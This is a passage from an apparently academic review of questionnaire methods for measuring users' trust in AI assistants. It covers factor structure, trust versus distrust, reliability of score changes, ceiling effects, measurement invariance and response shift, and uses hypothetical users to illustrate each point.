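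| Item | Loading on the cognitive factor |
| --- | --- |
| Consistent | 0.93 |
| Competent | 0.90 |
| Predictable | 0.89 |
| Honest | 0.69 |

On this evidence, predictability is part of competence, and honesty is too, to a lesser extent. But an analysis usually needs at least three closely related items to detect a factor reliably, and only two, "predictable" and "consistent", were clearly about predictability. Participants also learned about the agent's behaviour from just three sentences. Someone would need to watch an assistant make the same mistake several times to see that it can be both predictable and incompetent.

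The selection of items also made the two factors look more distinct than they were in people's answers. Shang and colleagues dropped six pairs that didn't belong clearly to one factor, including "insincere–sincere", "malicious–benevolent" and "harmful–well-intentioned". This is standard practice and makes for cleaner scales, but it removed some of the words a researcher would most want for separating integrity from benevolence. With all 33 pairs included, the two factors correlated at 0.78.

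*Public trust in generative artificial intelligence in China* (2026) describes a 14-item pilot questionnaire whose designers classed stable performance as part of competence before collecting any data. Its items covered five areas, including competence, benevolence and integrity, but the answers suggested only three factors. Among the employees rating their supervisors, the one item about consistency was also one of the two negatively worded items, so its high loading could reflect either its content or its wording. It is still unclear whether users hold a separate belief about predictability. Testing this would take several items about predictability, some worded positively and some negatively, and raters who have seen the assistant handle similar requests more than once.

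### Trust and distrust, or positive and negative wording

Negative wording also matters for Jian and colleagues' scale, whose five negative and seven positive items are supposed to measure a single dimension. In *To Trust or Distrust AI*, Scharowski, Perrig and colleagues (2025) tested whether they do with 1,485 Americans. Each participant watched a video of a chatbot and one of a self-driving car, and filled in the scale after each. One system performed well and the other failed. The chatbot either answered simple questions correctly or gave wrong answers, such as that the sky is brown. The car either drove safely or seemed not to slow down for a pedestrian.

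A single factor fitted poorly (CFI 0.887, RMSEA 0.157). Separate factors for the positive and negative items fitted better (CFI 0.952, RMSEA 0.103), though the RMSEA was still well above the usual limit. The trust score (positive items) and the distrust score (negative items) correlated at −0.70, much weaker than the correlation of about −0.95 that Jian and colleagues had found in ratings of words. Scharowski and colleagues advise researchers to report the two scores separately and never combine them.

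Even the −0.70 correlation is due in large part to the study's design, because half the ratings were of systems that worked and half were of systems that failed. The published means and standard deviations imply a correlation of only about −0.46 among people who had watched the same video.

There is a good theoretical case for treating trust and distrust as two dimensions. Someone who has never used a chatbot may have no grounds for either, and a single score doesn't show this, as when Jonas rated Jian's items without having an opinion. Scharowski and colleagues also argue that a user can have high trust and high distrust at once, for example by trusting a chatbot to write poems but distrusting its scientific references. This example is less convincing, because the two attitudes concern different tasks, and a questionnaire that specified the task could record them on a single dimension.

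The second factor may instead come from the wording. Some people tend to agree with whatever they read, and others misread negative statements or skim past them. Either habit makes the negative items correlate with one another for reasons unrelated to suspicion. Scharowski and colleagues acknowledge this possibility and note that mixed wording has distorted results for questionnaires about usability and website design. They reply that there is a theoretical reason to expect two factors for trust, but there was none in those cases. That reason doesn't show that this second factor reflects suspicion rather than wording.

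Their better evidence is that trust and distrust were related to emotions in different ways:

| | Positive emotions | Negative emotions |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Trust score | 0.41 | −0.32 |
| Distrust score | −0.17 | 0.46 |

The table fits with trust and distrust being distinct, but it also fits with their being opposites if some participants tend to agree with every item. If they were opposites and nobody had this tendency, each column would contain the same number twice with opposite signs. People who give high ratings to everything push all four correlations upwards, which strengthens the two positive ones and weakens the two negative ones.

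*Re-examining the Trust in Autonomy (TIA) Scale as Trust and Distrust Factors* (Wright, Fiore and colleagues, 2024) came to the same conclusion as Scharowski and colleagues, using data from US Army experiments in which people worked with an automated system and filled in Jian's scale after each trial. The two factors correlated at 0.56 across 503 questionnaires, and at 0.69 when the researchers used only the first questionnaire from each of 91 people. The correlations are positive because the researchers had reversed the negative items.

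Wright and colleagues then analysed the scores of 20 people who had each completed four trials. Trust and distrust scores followed significantly different paths, which they took as support for keeping the two separate. But they had not reversed the distrust items for this analysis, so even perfectly opposite scores would have followed different paths, with one rising as the other fell. Between the third and fourth trials, trust fell by 0.66 points and distrust rose by 0.41, so both showed a worse opinion of the system.

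Wright and colleagues also report that trust scores were related to the system's perceived reliability in all four trials, while distrust scores were significantly related to it in only one. A difference like this is plausible, because people can be suspicious of a system for reasons other than its errors. But with 20 people, one correlation can easily reach significance while another of similar size does not.

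To separate the two explanations, researchers would need to vary wording and content independently. They could add a positively worded item about the absence of suspicion, such as "The assistant is open with me", and a negatively worded item about the absence of confidence, such as "I can't depend on the assistant's answers". The first item should load on the same factor as the items about deception if distrust is a real dimension, and the second should do so if wording creates the second factor. Sun and colleagues' scale can't settle the question, because all five items in its perceived risk factor are negative and all the others are positive or describe something to the AI's credit.

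Until someone runs such a test, it is sensible to report the two scores separately, since a researcher can combine them later. Calling the second score "distrust" is riskier. If Jonas's second score rises during a conversation while his trust score stays the same, he may have become suspicious, or he may have started reading the negative items less carefully.

### How reliable is the gap between two subscales?

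Researchers who measure integrity and benevolence separately often want to compare them. If Marta rates an assistant 5.5 on integrity and 4.5 on benevolence, she seems to think that it is honest but not especially on her side. This interpretation depends on the one-point difference, and the difference between two scores can be much less reliable than the scores themselves.

The reason is that subtraction removes whatever the two scores have in common, which is mostly true score, and keeps the errors of both. Suppose the two subscales have the same variance, V, and their errors are unrelated. If r is the observed correlation between them, the difference has a variance of 2V(1 − r). The part of this that comes from true scores is 2V(mean reliability − r). Dividing the second expression by the first gives

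reliability of the difference = (mean reliability − r) / (1 − r)

When the correlation between two subscales, r, is 0, the difference between their scores is as reliable as the subscales are on average. As r approaches the subscales' mean reliability, the reliability of the difference falls toward zero.

Liu and colleagues report an alpha of 0.94 for the merged scale. The separate benevolence and integrity subscales would probably have had lower alphas because they are shorter. But even if each had a reliability of 0.94, measurement error would reduce a latent correlation of 0.966 to 0.966 × 0.94, or about 0.91, in the observed scores. The difference between a user's two scores would then have a reliability of (0.94 − 0.908) / (1 − 0.908), or about 0.35, so roughly two-thirds of the variation in that difference across users would be error. If each subscale had a reliability of 0.85, which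 many researchers would consider good, the reliability of the difference would be only 0.16.

The same formula gives better results for subscales that overlap less:

| Ratings | Subscales | Reliabilities | Observed correlation | Reliability of the difference |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Liu and colleagues | Benevolence and integrity | 0.94 assumed for both | 0.91 | 0.35 |
| Employees rating supervisors | Ability and integrity | 0.83 and 0.75 | 0.67 | 0.36 |
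| Employees rating supervisors | Benevolence and integrity | 0.83 and 0.75 | 0.59 | 0.49 |
| Sun and colleagues | Competence, and benevolence with integrity | 0.86 and 0.81 | 0.55 | 0.63 |
| Scharowski and colleagues | Trust and reversed distrust | 0.94 and 0.88 | 0.70 | 0.70 |

Even 0.70 is modest for drawing conclusions about one person. Averages over many users are more precise because random errors largely cancel out. A researcher may therefore be able to show that a group rates an assistant as more competent than honest without being able to show that any particular member does.

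### Moving apart after an event

Two beliefs can be highly correlated across people and still change separately. Kitchen and bedroom temperatures are strongly correlated across houses, because some houses are warm and others cold, but opening a bedroom window will cool the bedroom more than the kitchen. Similarly, nearly everyone who thinks an assistant is honest may also think it is well-meaning, until it does something that counts against only one of those beliefs.

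The low reliability of the gap in Liu and colleagues' data is compatible with this. If scores on each subscale have a standard deviation of 1.3 points and a reliability of 0.94, the error in the gap has a standard deviation of 0.45. That error isn't very large, but the true gaps vary even less. Their standard deviation is only 0.33, because hardly anyone thinks the assistant is honest but ill-meaning, or the reverse. If an event moved the two beliefs apart for some users but not others, so that the true gaps had a standard deviation of 1 point, the same questionnaire would measure them with a reliability of 0.83.

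There is some evidence that correlated dimensions respond differently to information. In Liu and colleagues' experiment, participants who read that the chatbot was Chinese rated it lower on human-like trust than those who read that it was American (d = 0.26), but the two groups rated its functionality almost the same. In the study with the short descriptions, Shang and colleagues varied whether the agent gave people emotional or practical reasons to trust it. Emotional reasons raised affective trust more, and practical reasons raised cognitive trust more, although the two factors correlated at 0.78.

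The separation isn't always this clear. Shang and colleagues also showed 44 people two chatbots' replies to someone who felt lonely, one warm and one cold. The warm chatbot scored 0.95 points higher on affective trust and 0.80 points higher on cognitive trust. Participants may have let a general impression shape both ratings, or they may have correctly judged that a cold reply to a lonely person is also less competent.

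All of these results compare ratings of different descriptions or chatbots. None of them shows one user's beliefs about one assistant coming apart during a conversation. To test that, researchers could give users a working assistant, have them rate all four beliefs, randomly assign them to one of several events, and have them rate the beliefs again. Each event should count against one belief and leave the others alone as far as possible:

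| Event | Belief that should fall most |
| --- | --- |
| The assistant gives a wrong deadline after warning that it isn't sure | Competence |
| It gives the right deadline, but the user discovers that it lied about checking the tax office's website | Integrity |
| It recommends its maker's paid service over a free one that is just as good, and openly says why | Benevolence |
| It answers a question well, then refuses to answer a nearly identical one | Predictability |

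If competence ratings fell more than integrity ratings after the wrong deadline, which was an honest error, but integrity ratings fell more after the lie, that would suggest users judge the two separately. A single general impression can't easily produce that reversal. The larger fall in competence after the wrong deadline wouldn't be enough on its own, because the competence items might simply be more sensitive and fall further after every event. A control group with no event would show how much the ratings drift on their own. Researchers could also check whether the beliefs form separate factors within individual users over time, but that requires many ratings from each person.

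Even if users passed this test, their ratings might still move together in ordinary conversations, because a real event rarely bears on only one of the four qualities. When the assistant confidently gives Marta a wrong deadline, she can't tell whether it made an honest mistake or made the date up. She could reasonably lower her ratings of both its competence and its integrity without confusing the two.

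## How much a score must move to show that one person's trust has changed

When Marta's rating fell from 6 to 3 after the wrong deadline, she may have lost trust in the assistant, or she may have answered a little too high the first time and a little too low the second. Asking whether she now doubts its competence or its honesty is useful only if the fall is larger than measurement error would normally produce. To judge that, researchers need to know how much error one person's ratings contain from one moment to the next. Most papers report Cronbach's alpha from a single sitting, which doesn't measure this error.

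### Why a high alpha is not enough

Alpha, like any reliability figure from a single sitting, can be high mainly because people differ a lot from one another. To follow Marta through a conversation, a questionnaire has to detect changes in her trust over five minutes, which may be much smaller than the differences between people.

It helps to split each score into three parts:

score = the person's usual level + departure from that level at this prompt + error

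If the parts are unrelated, their variances add up. In a single sitting, the first two parts both count as true score:

reliability in one sitting = (variance of usual levels + variance of departures) / total variance

Marta's usual level is the same at every prompt, so it can't help anyone to see whether her trust has moved. For that, the relevant figure is

within-person reliability = variance of departures / (variance of departures + variance of error)

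Suppose the variance of users' usual levels is 1.5, the variance of their departures from those levels is 0.3, and the error variance is 0.2. Reliability in one sitting is then 1.8 / 2.0, or 0.90, which most researchers would consider good. Within-person reliability is only 0.3 / 0.5, or 0.60, so 40 per cent of the variance in a typical user's scores over time is error.

James Cranford and colleagues proposed a version of this formula in 2006 for diary studies of mood. They divide the error variance of a single item by the number of items, because errors partly cancel in an average. In the example, an error variance of 0.2 for a three-item scale implies 0.6 for one item, so a single item's within-person reliability would be only 0.3 / 0.9, or 0.33.

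Geldhof, Preacher and Zyphur (2014), in *Reliability Estimation in a Multilevel Confirmatory Factor Analysis Framework*, object that Cranford's method mixes stable error with error that varies from one occasion to the next. If Jonas always takes "reliable" to mean "available when I need it", his answer to that item will be off by a similar amount every time, and this stable error will cancel out when a researcher subtracts one score from another. The varying error creates the appearance of change. Geldhof and colleagues separate the two by fitting one factor model to the differences between people and another to each person's movement around their own average, then calculating a reliability for each. They also point out that a single reliability calculated from all the data blends these two. When most of the variance lies between people, the blend mainly describes how well the scale tells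 people apart.

*Reliability of Composite Scores With Multilevel Data* (Lai, 2021) uses data from a study in which 2,022 Americans answered questions about their positive feelings, such as "Did you feel confident?", on eight days. Alpha was 0.83 for all the scores together but only 0.65 for each person's variation around their own average. About 78 per cent of the variance in true scores came from stable differences between people.

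Within-person reliability can be higher than this. *The modified German subjective vitality scale (SVS-GM)* cites a diary study in which a three-item scale of how energetic people felt had a reliability of 0.97 between people and 0.93 within them. So a short scale can track change well, but a researcher has to check this with data from the same people over time.

Within-person reliability also depends on what happens during the study. If an assistant performs equally well throughout a conversation, users' trust may hardly change, and then nearly all the change in their scores will be error, even if the questionnaire is good. The same questionnaire's within-person reliability could be high in a study where the assistant makes a serious mistake halfway through.

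*Ecological Momentary Assessment as a Measure of Intervention Change*, for example, covers four trials of digital mental health programmes. In one of its samples, participants rated how much they were ruminating, or dwelling on negative thoughts, before and after the programme. On a conventional questionnaire, alpha was 0.94 the first time and 0.95 the second, and the reliability of the change was 0.90. This was high partly because the two scores correlated at only 0.55, which suggests that people had really changed by different amounts. The formula given earlier for the gap between two subscales also works for the gap between two occasions, and it gives a similar result, (0.945 − 0.55) / (1 − 0.55) = 0.88. If the two scores had correlated at 0.90, as ratings a few minutes apart easily might, the reliability of the change would have been 0.45.

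### Two trust scales that barely agree

Reliability within persons would not be enough if different trust scales measured different changes. *Multilevel confirmatory factor analysis reveals two distinct human–automation trust constructs* (Yamani, Long and colleagues, 2024) compared two widely used scales with data from 129 students in four flight-simulator experiments. The students steered and watched engine gauges with the help of an imperfect alarm, and rated their trust in the alarm after each trial. One scale was Jian's, and the other was a version of Madsen and Gregor's that Eric Chancey and colleagues had adapted to measure Lee and See's performance, process and purpose.

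Each student had filled in the scales more than once, so Yamani and colleagues could fit the same factor model both to differences between students and to differences between one student's trials. As they expected, Jian's scale had trust and distrust factors, and Chancey's had performance, process and purpose factors. But the two scales were only weakly related. Jian's trust factor predicted Chancey's three factors to a small or moderate degree, and Jian's distrust factor predicted none of them.

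The scales also led to different conclusions about the same experiments. In one, students rated their trust higher on Jian's scale when they had three tasks at once than when they had two, but their ratings on Chancey's scale hardly differed. In another, the demands of the work affected ratings on Chancey's scale but not on Jian's.

This result is a reason not to treat a change on one trust scale as a change in trust in general, but the problem may be smaller for AI assistants. The alarm worked the same way in all four experiments, which differed mostly in the students' workload. The students had little reason to change their minds about the alarm, so quirks of each scale could account for much of the change in scores. If an assistant started giving obviously wrong answers, scores on both scales would probably fall. It is harder to predict whether they would fall by similar amounts or recover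 at the same time.

### Calculating the smallest detectable change

Medical researchers have long had to decide whether one patient's questionnaire score has really changed. Their usual answer is the smallest detectable change, which *Minimal changes in health status questionnaires* gives as

smallest detectable change = 1.96 × √2 × standard error of measurement

The standard error of measurement (SEM) is the typical size of the error in one score, in points on the scale. It equals SD × √(1 − reliability), where SD is the standard deviation of the scores. The smallest detectable change between two scores is 1.96 × √2 × SEM. The √2 is there because both scores contain error, and 1.96 is the multiplier for a 95 per cent interval. If a person's true score stays the same and the errors follow a normal distribution, their two scores will differ by more than this amount only about one time in twenty.

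McGrath and colleagues didn't publish a smallest detectable change for their three-item version of Jian's scale, but their figures are enough for a rough one. In the study that varied the assistant's performance, 91 people answered the short form. The standard deviation was 1.37 among those who had read about the bad assistant and 1.09 among those who had read about the good one. With the gap between the two groups included, the standard deviation for everyone is about 1.78. Alpha was 0.97, so

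standard error of measurement = 1.78 × √0.03 ≈ 0.31

smallest detectable change = 1.96 × √2 × 0.31 ≈ 0.85

The standard deviation and the reliability have to describe the same people. Marta is dealing with only one assistant, but the standard deviation within one group, about 1.24, can't be paired with the alpha of 0.97, which describes both groups together. That would make the threshold too low, at 0.59. With the same amount of error, reliability within a group would be about 0.94, and the threshold would again be 0.85.

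An average of three whole-number ratings can only change in steps of a third of a point. Two steps, or 0.67, is below the threshold, so Marta's score would have to fall by three steps, a full point, before a researcher could say that it had changed by more than error would usually explain. That would happen, for example, if she lowered all three ratings by one point or one of them by three.

Jian's full twelve-item scale gives almost the same threshold, about 0.81. A single item has a higher threshold because it contains more error. By the Spearman–Brown formula, which predicts how reliability changes with the length of a scale, the reliability of one of the three items equals their average correlation, about 0.915 (rounded to 0.92 earlier). With the same standard deviation, the smallest detectable change is about 1.4 points. A single item should vary slightly more than an average of three,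 which would bring the threshold closer to 1.5. Because ratings are whole numbers, a user's answer has to move by 2 points in practice.

By this standard, Marta's fall from 6 to 3 and her rise from 3 to 5 are both detectable, but the one-point difference between her first and last ratings is not. Her trust may have returned to exactly its starting level or remained two points below it, so the 5 doesn't show that her recovery was only partial.

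A change below the threshold isn't evidence that trust stayed the same. If Marta's true score on the short form fell by 0.85 points, the observed fall would exceed the 0.85 threshold only about half the time. Her true score would have to fall by about 1.2 points for an 80 per cent chance of detecting the change.

### Why these thresholds are probably too low

Alpha only reflects errors that make the items disagree. If Marta's thumb slips on "reliable" but not on "confident", the two answers will differ and alpha will be lower. If she is briefly irritable, she may take a point off all three items. They will still agree, so the drop will look like part of her true score, even though it would disappear by the next prompt.

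The short form is especially vulnerable to this because its three items are so similar. Someone who has just given a 5 to "I can trust the AI assistant" is likely to give a 5 to "I am confident in the AI assistant" without thinking again. The second answer then repeats any error in the first, which raises alpha without making the score more accurate.

It is better to ask the same people twice when nothing relevant has changed. *Psychological, psychiatric, and behavioral sciences measurement scales* recommends test–retest reliability for data collected over time. McGrath and colleagues' studies can't provide this for the short form because each person gave only one rating. Larasati and colleagues' AI trust scale had a test–retest reliability of 0.74, well below its alpha of 0.95.

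The table shows how much the threshold depends on this figure if the standard deviation is still 1.78:

| Reliability | Source of the figure | Smallest detectable change |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.97 | Alpha for the three-item form | 0.85 |
| 0.915 | Spearman–Brown estimate for one item | 1.4 |
| 0.90 | Assumed | 1.6 |
| 0.80 | Assumed | 2.2 |
| 0.74 | Retest of Larasati and colleagues' scale | 2.5 |

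If the reliability of Marta's single rating were 0.80, her rise from 3 to 5 after the apology would no longer be detectable, but her fall from 6 to 3 would still be detectable even at 0.74. The last row is only an illustration, because it combines the spread of scores from one study with the retest figure from another. If scores varied less among the people in Larasati and colleagues' retest than in the study that supplied the spread, the error behind their 0.74 would be smaller than the table implies.

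*Preliminary validation of the insomnia severity index in Danish outpatients* gives a common rule of thumb that reliability above 0.70 is enough for comparing groups, but judging individuals requires more than 0.90. By this rule, an alpha of 0.97 is high enough for both uses, but a test-retest reliability of 0.74 is enough only for comparing groups.

Retesting overestimates a scale's reliability if people remember their first answers and repeat them. It underestimates reliability if their trust really changes between tests, because researchers will mistake the change for error. *Responsiveness and minimum important change of the Pharmacotherapeutic Symptom Evaluation-20–Australian version*, a study of a questionnaire on medicine side effects and other symptoms, deals with the second problem by estimating reliability only from participants who said they were "about the same" as before. A trust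 researcher could do the same, although users may not accurately remember how much they trusted an assistant ten minutes ago.

Scales tested on written stories allow a neater design. *Psychometric assessment of three newly developed implementation outcome measures* had counsellors rate a treatment described in a short story, then randomly assigned them to receive either the same story again or its opposite. Ratings of the repeated story show how much people's answers vary when nothing has changed, and ratings of the opposite story show whether the scale detects a change. McGrath and colleagues' stories about the phone-plan assistant would suit this design. The design would still miss some of the error in a real conversation, where the user is busy with a task and has a new reply on the screen each time.

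Even a high threshold only rules out random error. *The reliability of repeated TMS measures in older adults*, which applies the same calculation to responses to magnetic brain stimulation, warns that a "real change" in this sense doesn't imply a change in what the researcher wants to measure. Marta's score could move by three points because she has started to read the question differently.

### More than two ratings

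The usual threshold applies to the difference between two scores chosen in advance. If a researcher instead collects ten ratings from one user during a conversation and looks for the largest drop, measurement error alone is much more likely to produce a drop that exceeds the threshold.

If a user's trust never changes and their ratings vary only through random error, the gap between the highest and lowest of ten ratings will average about 3.1 times the standard error of measurement. The smallest detectable change is only 2.8 times the standard error, so a researcher who compares those two ratings will more often than not conclude that the user's trust has changed. Keeping the risk of this error at 5 per cent requires a threshold of about 4.5 times the standard error. That is 1.4 points on the three-item form and 2.3 on a single item, even with the optimistic figures based on alpha.

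Extra ratings are more useful when the researcher knows in advance when to expect a change. If the assistant makes a planned mistake after the fourth reply, the researcher can compare the average of Marta's first four ratings with the average of her next four. Averaging four ratings halves the random error, which brings the threshold for a single item down from 1.4 to about 0.7. This works only if the errors at different prompts are unrelated, and a bad mood lasting all evening would make them related. Averaging also understates short-lived changes. If Marta's trust collapsed after the mistake but recovered two replies later, the average would show only part of the fall.

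### Groups need much smaller changes

Random errors also cancel out across people. *Responsiveness and minimal clinically important difference of EQ-5D-5L*, a study of heart patients, calculates the smallest detectable change for a group by dividing the individual value by the square root of the number of people. For 100 users answering a single item, this reduces the smallest detectable change from 1.4 points to 0.14. The standard error used to calculate that figure, which is the typical size of the measurement error in the mean change, is only about 0.07 points.

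Most experiments only need the average, so a one-item measure isn't as poor a choice as its individual threshold suggests.

The 0.07 covers measurement error only. One user's trust may fall by two points after a mistake while another's doesn't move, so the average change also depends on who is in the study. If true changes had a standard deviation of 1 point, the standard error of the mean change for 100 users would be about 0.12 instead of 0.07, and the 95 per cent margin would be about 0.24 points either way. A claim about users in general needs this larger standard error, because the 0.07 applies only to these 100 users.

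Errors that affect everyone in the same direction don't cancel out in the average. If all 100 users are tired by the tenth prompt and tend to choose the middle of the scale, the average will drift towards 4, and adding 900 more users will only make the drift easier to detect. A comparison group that answers the same prompts without seeing the mistake can show how much of the change comes from these errors.

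With enough users, even a trivial change becomes detectable. *Minimal changes in health status questionnaires* distinguishes the smallest detectable change from the minimal important change, the smallest that patients, clinicians or others concerned would consider important. For an assistant, an important change might be one that makes a user start or stop checking its answers. An average fall of 0.14 points probably wouldn't have that effect on many people. In an individual's scores, even an important change is likely to go undetected. If a fall of half a point were enough to make Marta start checking deadlines herself, it would be important, but a researcher couldn't distinguish it from error on any of the forms discussed here.

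### Is a fall from 7 to 5 the same as a fall from 5 to 3?

Every calculation so far has involved subtracting one rating from another, which makes sense only if the points on the scale are about equally far apart. Measurement theorists distinguish three cases that matter here:

| Level | What the numbers show | Example | Permitted claim about trust |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinal | Order only | Places in a race | "Marta's trust fell" |
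| Interval | Order and the size of differences | Temperature in Celsius | "It fell twice as far as Jonas's" |
| Ratio | Differences and a true zero | Length | "It fell by half" |

A rating from 1 to 7 is at least ordinal if the user applies the scale the same way each time. It is harder to show that the scale is interval, meaning that each step reflects the same change in trust. A user may be reluctant to give a 7 and need much more trust to move up from 6, but see little difference between 3 and 4.

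Unequal steps between ratings can change who appears to have lost more trust. Marta's rating fell from 6 to 3. If Jonas's fell from 7 to 5, she seems to have lost more, three points against two. But if the steps near the top are larger, so that ratings of 3, 5, 6 and 7 correspond to 3, 5, 7 and 10 units of trust, Marta has lost four units and Jonas has lost five. Both sets of numbers put the ratings in the same order, so the order alone can't show who lost more.

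Researchers could test whether a scale's steps are equal by having people rate several assistants and then asking them which of two gaps in trust is bigger, such as the one between the first and second assistants or the one between the third and fourth. If the steps are equal, the pair whose ratings are further apart should usually be the pair that people judge to be further apart. Without such evidence, conclusions are safest when they would still hold if some steps were moderately larger than others. A finding of a large average fall usually would hold, but a finding of a small difference between two falls that start at different points on the scale often would not.

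Some results don't depend on whether the points on a scale are evenly spaced. A researcher can report that 70 of 100 users gave a lower rating after the mistake and 10 gave a higher one. These counts leave out how far the ratings moved, but they hold even if the step from 6 to 7 is unusually large. Counting works best for a single item. With an average of three items, even the direction of a change can depend on the spacing, for instance if a user's confidence goes up by one point and their rating of the assistant's reliability goes down by one.

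Percentage changes are meaningful only on a scale with equal steps and a true zero, and a scale from 1 to 7 has no true zero. Marta's fall from 6 to 3 looks like a loss of 50 per cent. If the researcher had numbered the same seven boxes from 0 to 6, she would have gone from 5 to 2, a loss of 60 per cent. She ticked the same boxes in both cases, so neither percentage describes her trust. Starting the scale at 0 doesn't give it a true zero, because a user who ticks "not at all" for two assistants may still distrust one more than the other.

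Questions about how often the assistant will be right are an exception. If before the mistake Marta expected 80 per cent of its answers to be correct, and afterwards she expects 40 per cent, we can meaningfully say that her expectation has halved. This describes only her belief in its competence, and her willingness to depend on it may have fallen by a different proportion.

### Ceilings hide gains

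A user who starts with the top rating of 7 can't report more trust later, however well the assistant performs. *The Cumberland Ankle Instability Tool (CAIT) in the Dutch population* uses the common rule that a questionnaire has this problem, called a ceiling effect, if more than 15 per cent of people get the highest possible score.

That rule is too lenient for studies of change, because a user can score below the maximum and still be too close to it to show a detectable gain. On the three-item form, the smallest detectable gain in practice is a full point, so anyone who starts above 6 can't show one. Among people who read about McGrath and colleagues' good phone-plan assistant, the mean was 5.22 and the standard deviation 1.09. If their scores roughly followed a normal distribution, about a fifth of them were above 6. With a single item, a rating has to move by two points, so even users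 who start at 6, as Marta did, can't show a detectable gain. Her rating could rise by only one point, though it could fall by five.

When people already like an assistant, their trust scores tend to start high and have more room to fall than to rise, so trust will tend to look easy to lose and hard to gain. Trust may in fact behave this way, but the limits of the scale would create the same pattern even if it didn't.

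Averaging over more users doesn't help. If half of the users start at 5 and half at 7, the top of the scale, a run of excellent answers that raises everyone's trust by the equivalent of one point will move the first half to 6 and leave the second half at 7. The recorded average gain will be half a point, and the researcher might conclude that the good answers affected only the more sceptical users. If the assistant then makes a mistake that takes everyone back to where they started, the second half will still answer 7, so their scores will show neither the gain nor the loss.

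Users at the ceiling also make a questionnaire look more precise than it is. Someone whose trust is well above what a 7 requires will give a 7 every time they are asked, even if their trust and mood vary a good deal. A researcher who estimates error from such unvarying ratings will set the smallest detectable change too low for people in the middle of the scale.

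## Whether the questions keep their meaning as the conversation goes on

Marta's score can fall by much more than measurement error would explain even if she trusts the assistant as much as before. She may have changed what she means by "reliable", or what it takes for her to give a 6. Stone, Schneider and colleagues (2026) point out in *Intensive, Repeated Self-Report Measures* that researchers who ask the same questions many times usually assume, without saying so, that people interpret the questions and use the answer scale the same way throughout. Psychometricians call this measurement invariance. When it holds, equal trust produces equal expected answers at every prompt.

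### A model of one answer

Researchers usually test for invariance with a model of how trust leads to an answer on one item:

answer = intercept + loading × trust + error

Trust is the latent variable here. Its zero point is arbitrary, and researchers often set it at the group's average trust at the first prompt. The intercept is then the expected answer of someone with that much trust. The loading is how many points the expected answer rises when trust rises by one unit. The error term covers everything else that affects the answer on that occasion.

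Suppose the item "The assistant is reliable" has an intercept of 5.0 and a loading of 0.8. Marta's trust is half a unit above average, so her expected answer is 5.0 + 0.8 × 0.5, or 5.4. If her trust is the same at a later prompt, her expected answer is again 5.4, provided the intercept and loading still apply to her.

Marta then asks for a source, and the assistant cites a tax-office leaflet that doesn't exist. She already assumed that it invents a source now and then, so she is as willing to depend on it as before. But her definition of "reliable" becomes stricter, changing from "usually right" to "right, with sources that exist". Her intercept falls by 0.6, from 5.0 to 4.4, so her expected answer falls from 5.4 to 4.8, although her trust is unchanged.

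A real loss of 0.75 units of trust would also lower her answer by 0.6 points, because 0.8 × 0.75 = 0.6. With this item alone, nobody could tell which of the two explanations is correct.

### Four levels of invariance

Researchers can do better if many users answer several items at each prompt. They estimate an intercept and a loading for every item at every prompt, and then check how many of these they can force to be equal over time before the model fits noticeably worse. They usually add the constraints in four steps:

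| Level | What has to be equal over time | What researchers can compare |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Configural | Which items belong to which factor | Whether the items still divide into the same beliefs, but not how strong the beliefs are |
| Metric | The loadings too | How much users differ in trust, and how closely trust is related to other things, early and late in the conversation |
| Scalar | The intercepts too | The group's average trust at different prompts |
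| Strict | The error variances too | The spread and reliability of the raw scores |

Researchers need scalar invariance to conclude that average trust fell after a mistake. Metric invariance is enough for some comparisons between users. For example, if everyone's intercept falls by 0.6, the 0.6 cancels out when a researcher compares Marta's change with Jonas's.

The 0.6 shift doesn't cancel out in an experiment where only some users see the invented leaflet. The others have no reason to become stricter about "reliable", so the shift will appear as a difference between the groups, and the researcher may conclude that the leaflet damaged trust.

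Under a common rule, a scale passes each step if the CFI, the measure of fit described earlier, falls by less than 0.01. If one or two items fail, researchers often let those items vary and keep the others equal. They call this partial invariance and estimate the change in trust from the items that still match.

A scale can pass these tests even though its meaning has changed, because the tests detect a change only when items move relative to one another. If users become stricter only about "reliable", its average will fall while the averages for "I can trust the assistant" and "I am confident in the assistant" stay the same, and the tests can detect this. If users become stricter about all three by the same amount, and the loadings are equal, the answers will look the same as after a real loss of trust. The three-item version of Jian's scale is particularly at risk because its items are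 so similar that a new standard for one would probably affect the others.

The intercepts in these tests also describe a group. If a quarter of users become stricter by 0.6 points and the rest don't change, the group's intercept falls by only 0.15. If some users become stricter and others more lenient, the intercept may not change, and only the error variance will rise. A scale can therefore have scalar invariance for 500 users even if Marta's ratings at two prompts mean different things.

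### Three ways in which meaning can change

Medical researchers call this problem response shift. In *Response shift in patient-reported outcomes*, Vanier, Oort and colleagues (2021) trace the term to a 1979 study of a programme meant to make people less dogmatic. Participants rated themselves as more dogmatic afterwards, although interviews suggested that the programme had helped. The researchers attributed this to a change in participants' own standard for what counts as dogmatic. Vanier and colleagues say that response shift occurs when a change in the thing being measured doesn't fully explain the change in scores, and they describe three processes that can cause it.

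Recalibration is a change in a person's internal standard for the answer scale. Vanier and colleagues give the example of someone who rates their back pain as 5 out of 10, then has a kidney stone, and afterwards rates the same back pain as 3 because they now know how bad pain can get. Marta's stricter standard for "reliable" is also a recalibration. Recalibration can raise ratings too. If an assistant invents a court case for Jonas, he may afterwards rate a merely outdated answer as 4, when he would once have rated it as 3.

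Reprioritisation is a change in how much each part of a concept matters. Suppose Marta rates the assistant 6 for competence and 4 for integrity. While she is asking general questions about tax, competence makes up 70 per cent of her overall rating and integrity 30 per cent, so the overall rating is 0.7 × 6 + 0.3 × 4, or 5.4. When the assistant asks for her bank statements, the weights swap and the overall rating falls to 4.6, even though she hasn't changed her mind about either quality.

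Whether this fall is misleading depends on what the overall rating is supposed to measure. A researcher who treats it as a summary of Marta's beliefs will wrongly conclude that she now thinks less of the assistant. But if trust means willingness to depend on the assistant, she may be less willing now that her bank statements are involved, in which case the lower rating correctly reflects a change in her trust.

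Reconceptualisation is a change in what a person takes a concept to include. Jonas might at first rate an assistant as reliable because it is always online and replies quickly. After he discovers that it invented a reference, he rates "reliable" by whether its statements are true. *Response shifting*, a synthesis of 14 qualitative studies of health, reports that reconceptualisation commonly occurred together with reprioritisation, so researchers shouldn't expect the two to be neatly separated in users of AI assistants either.

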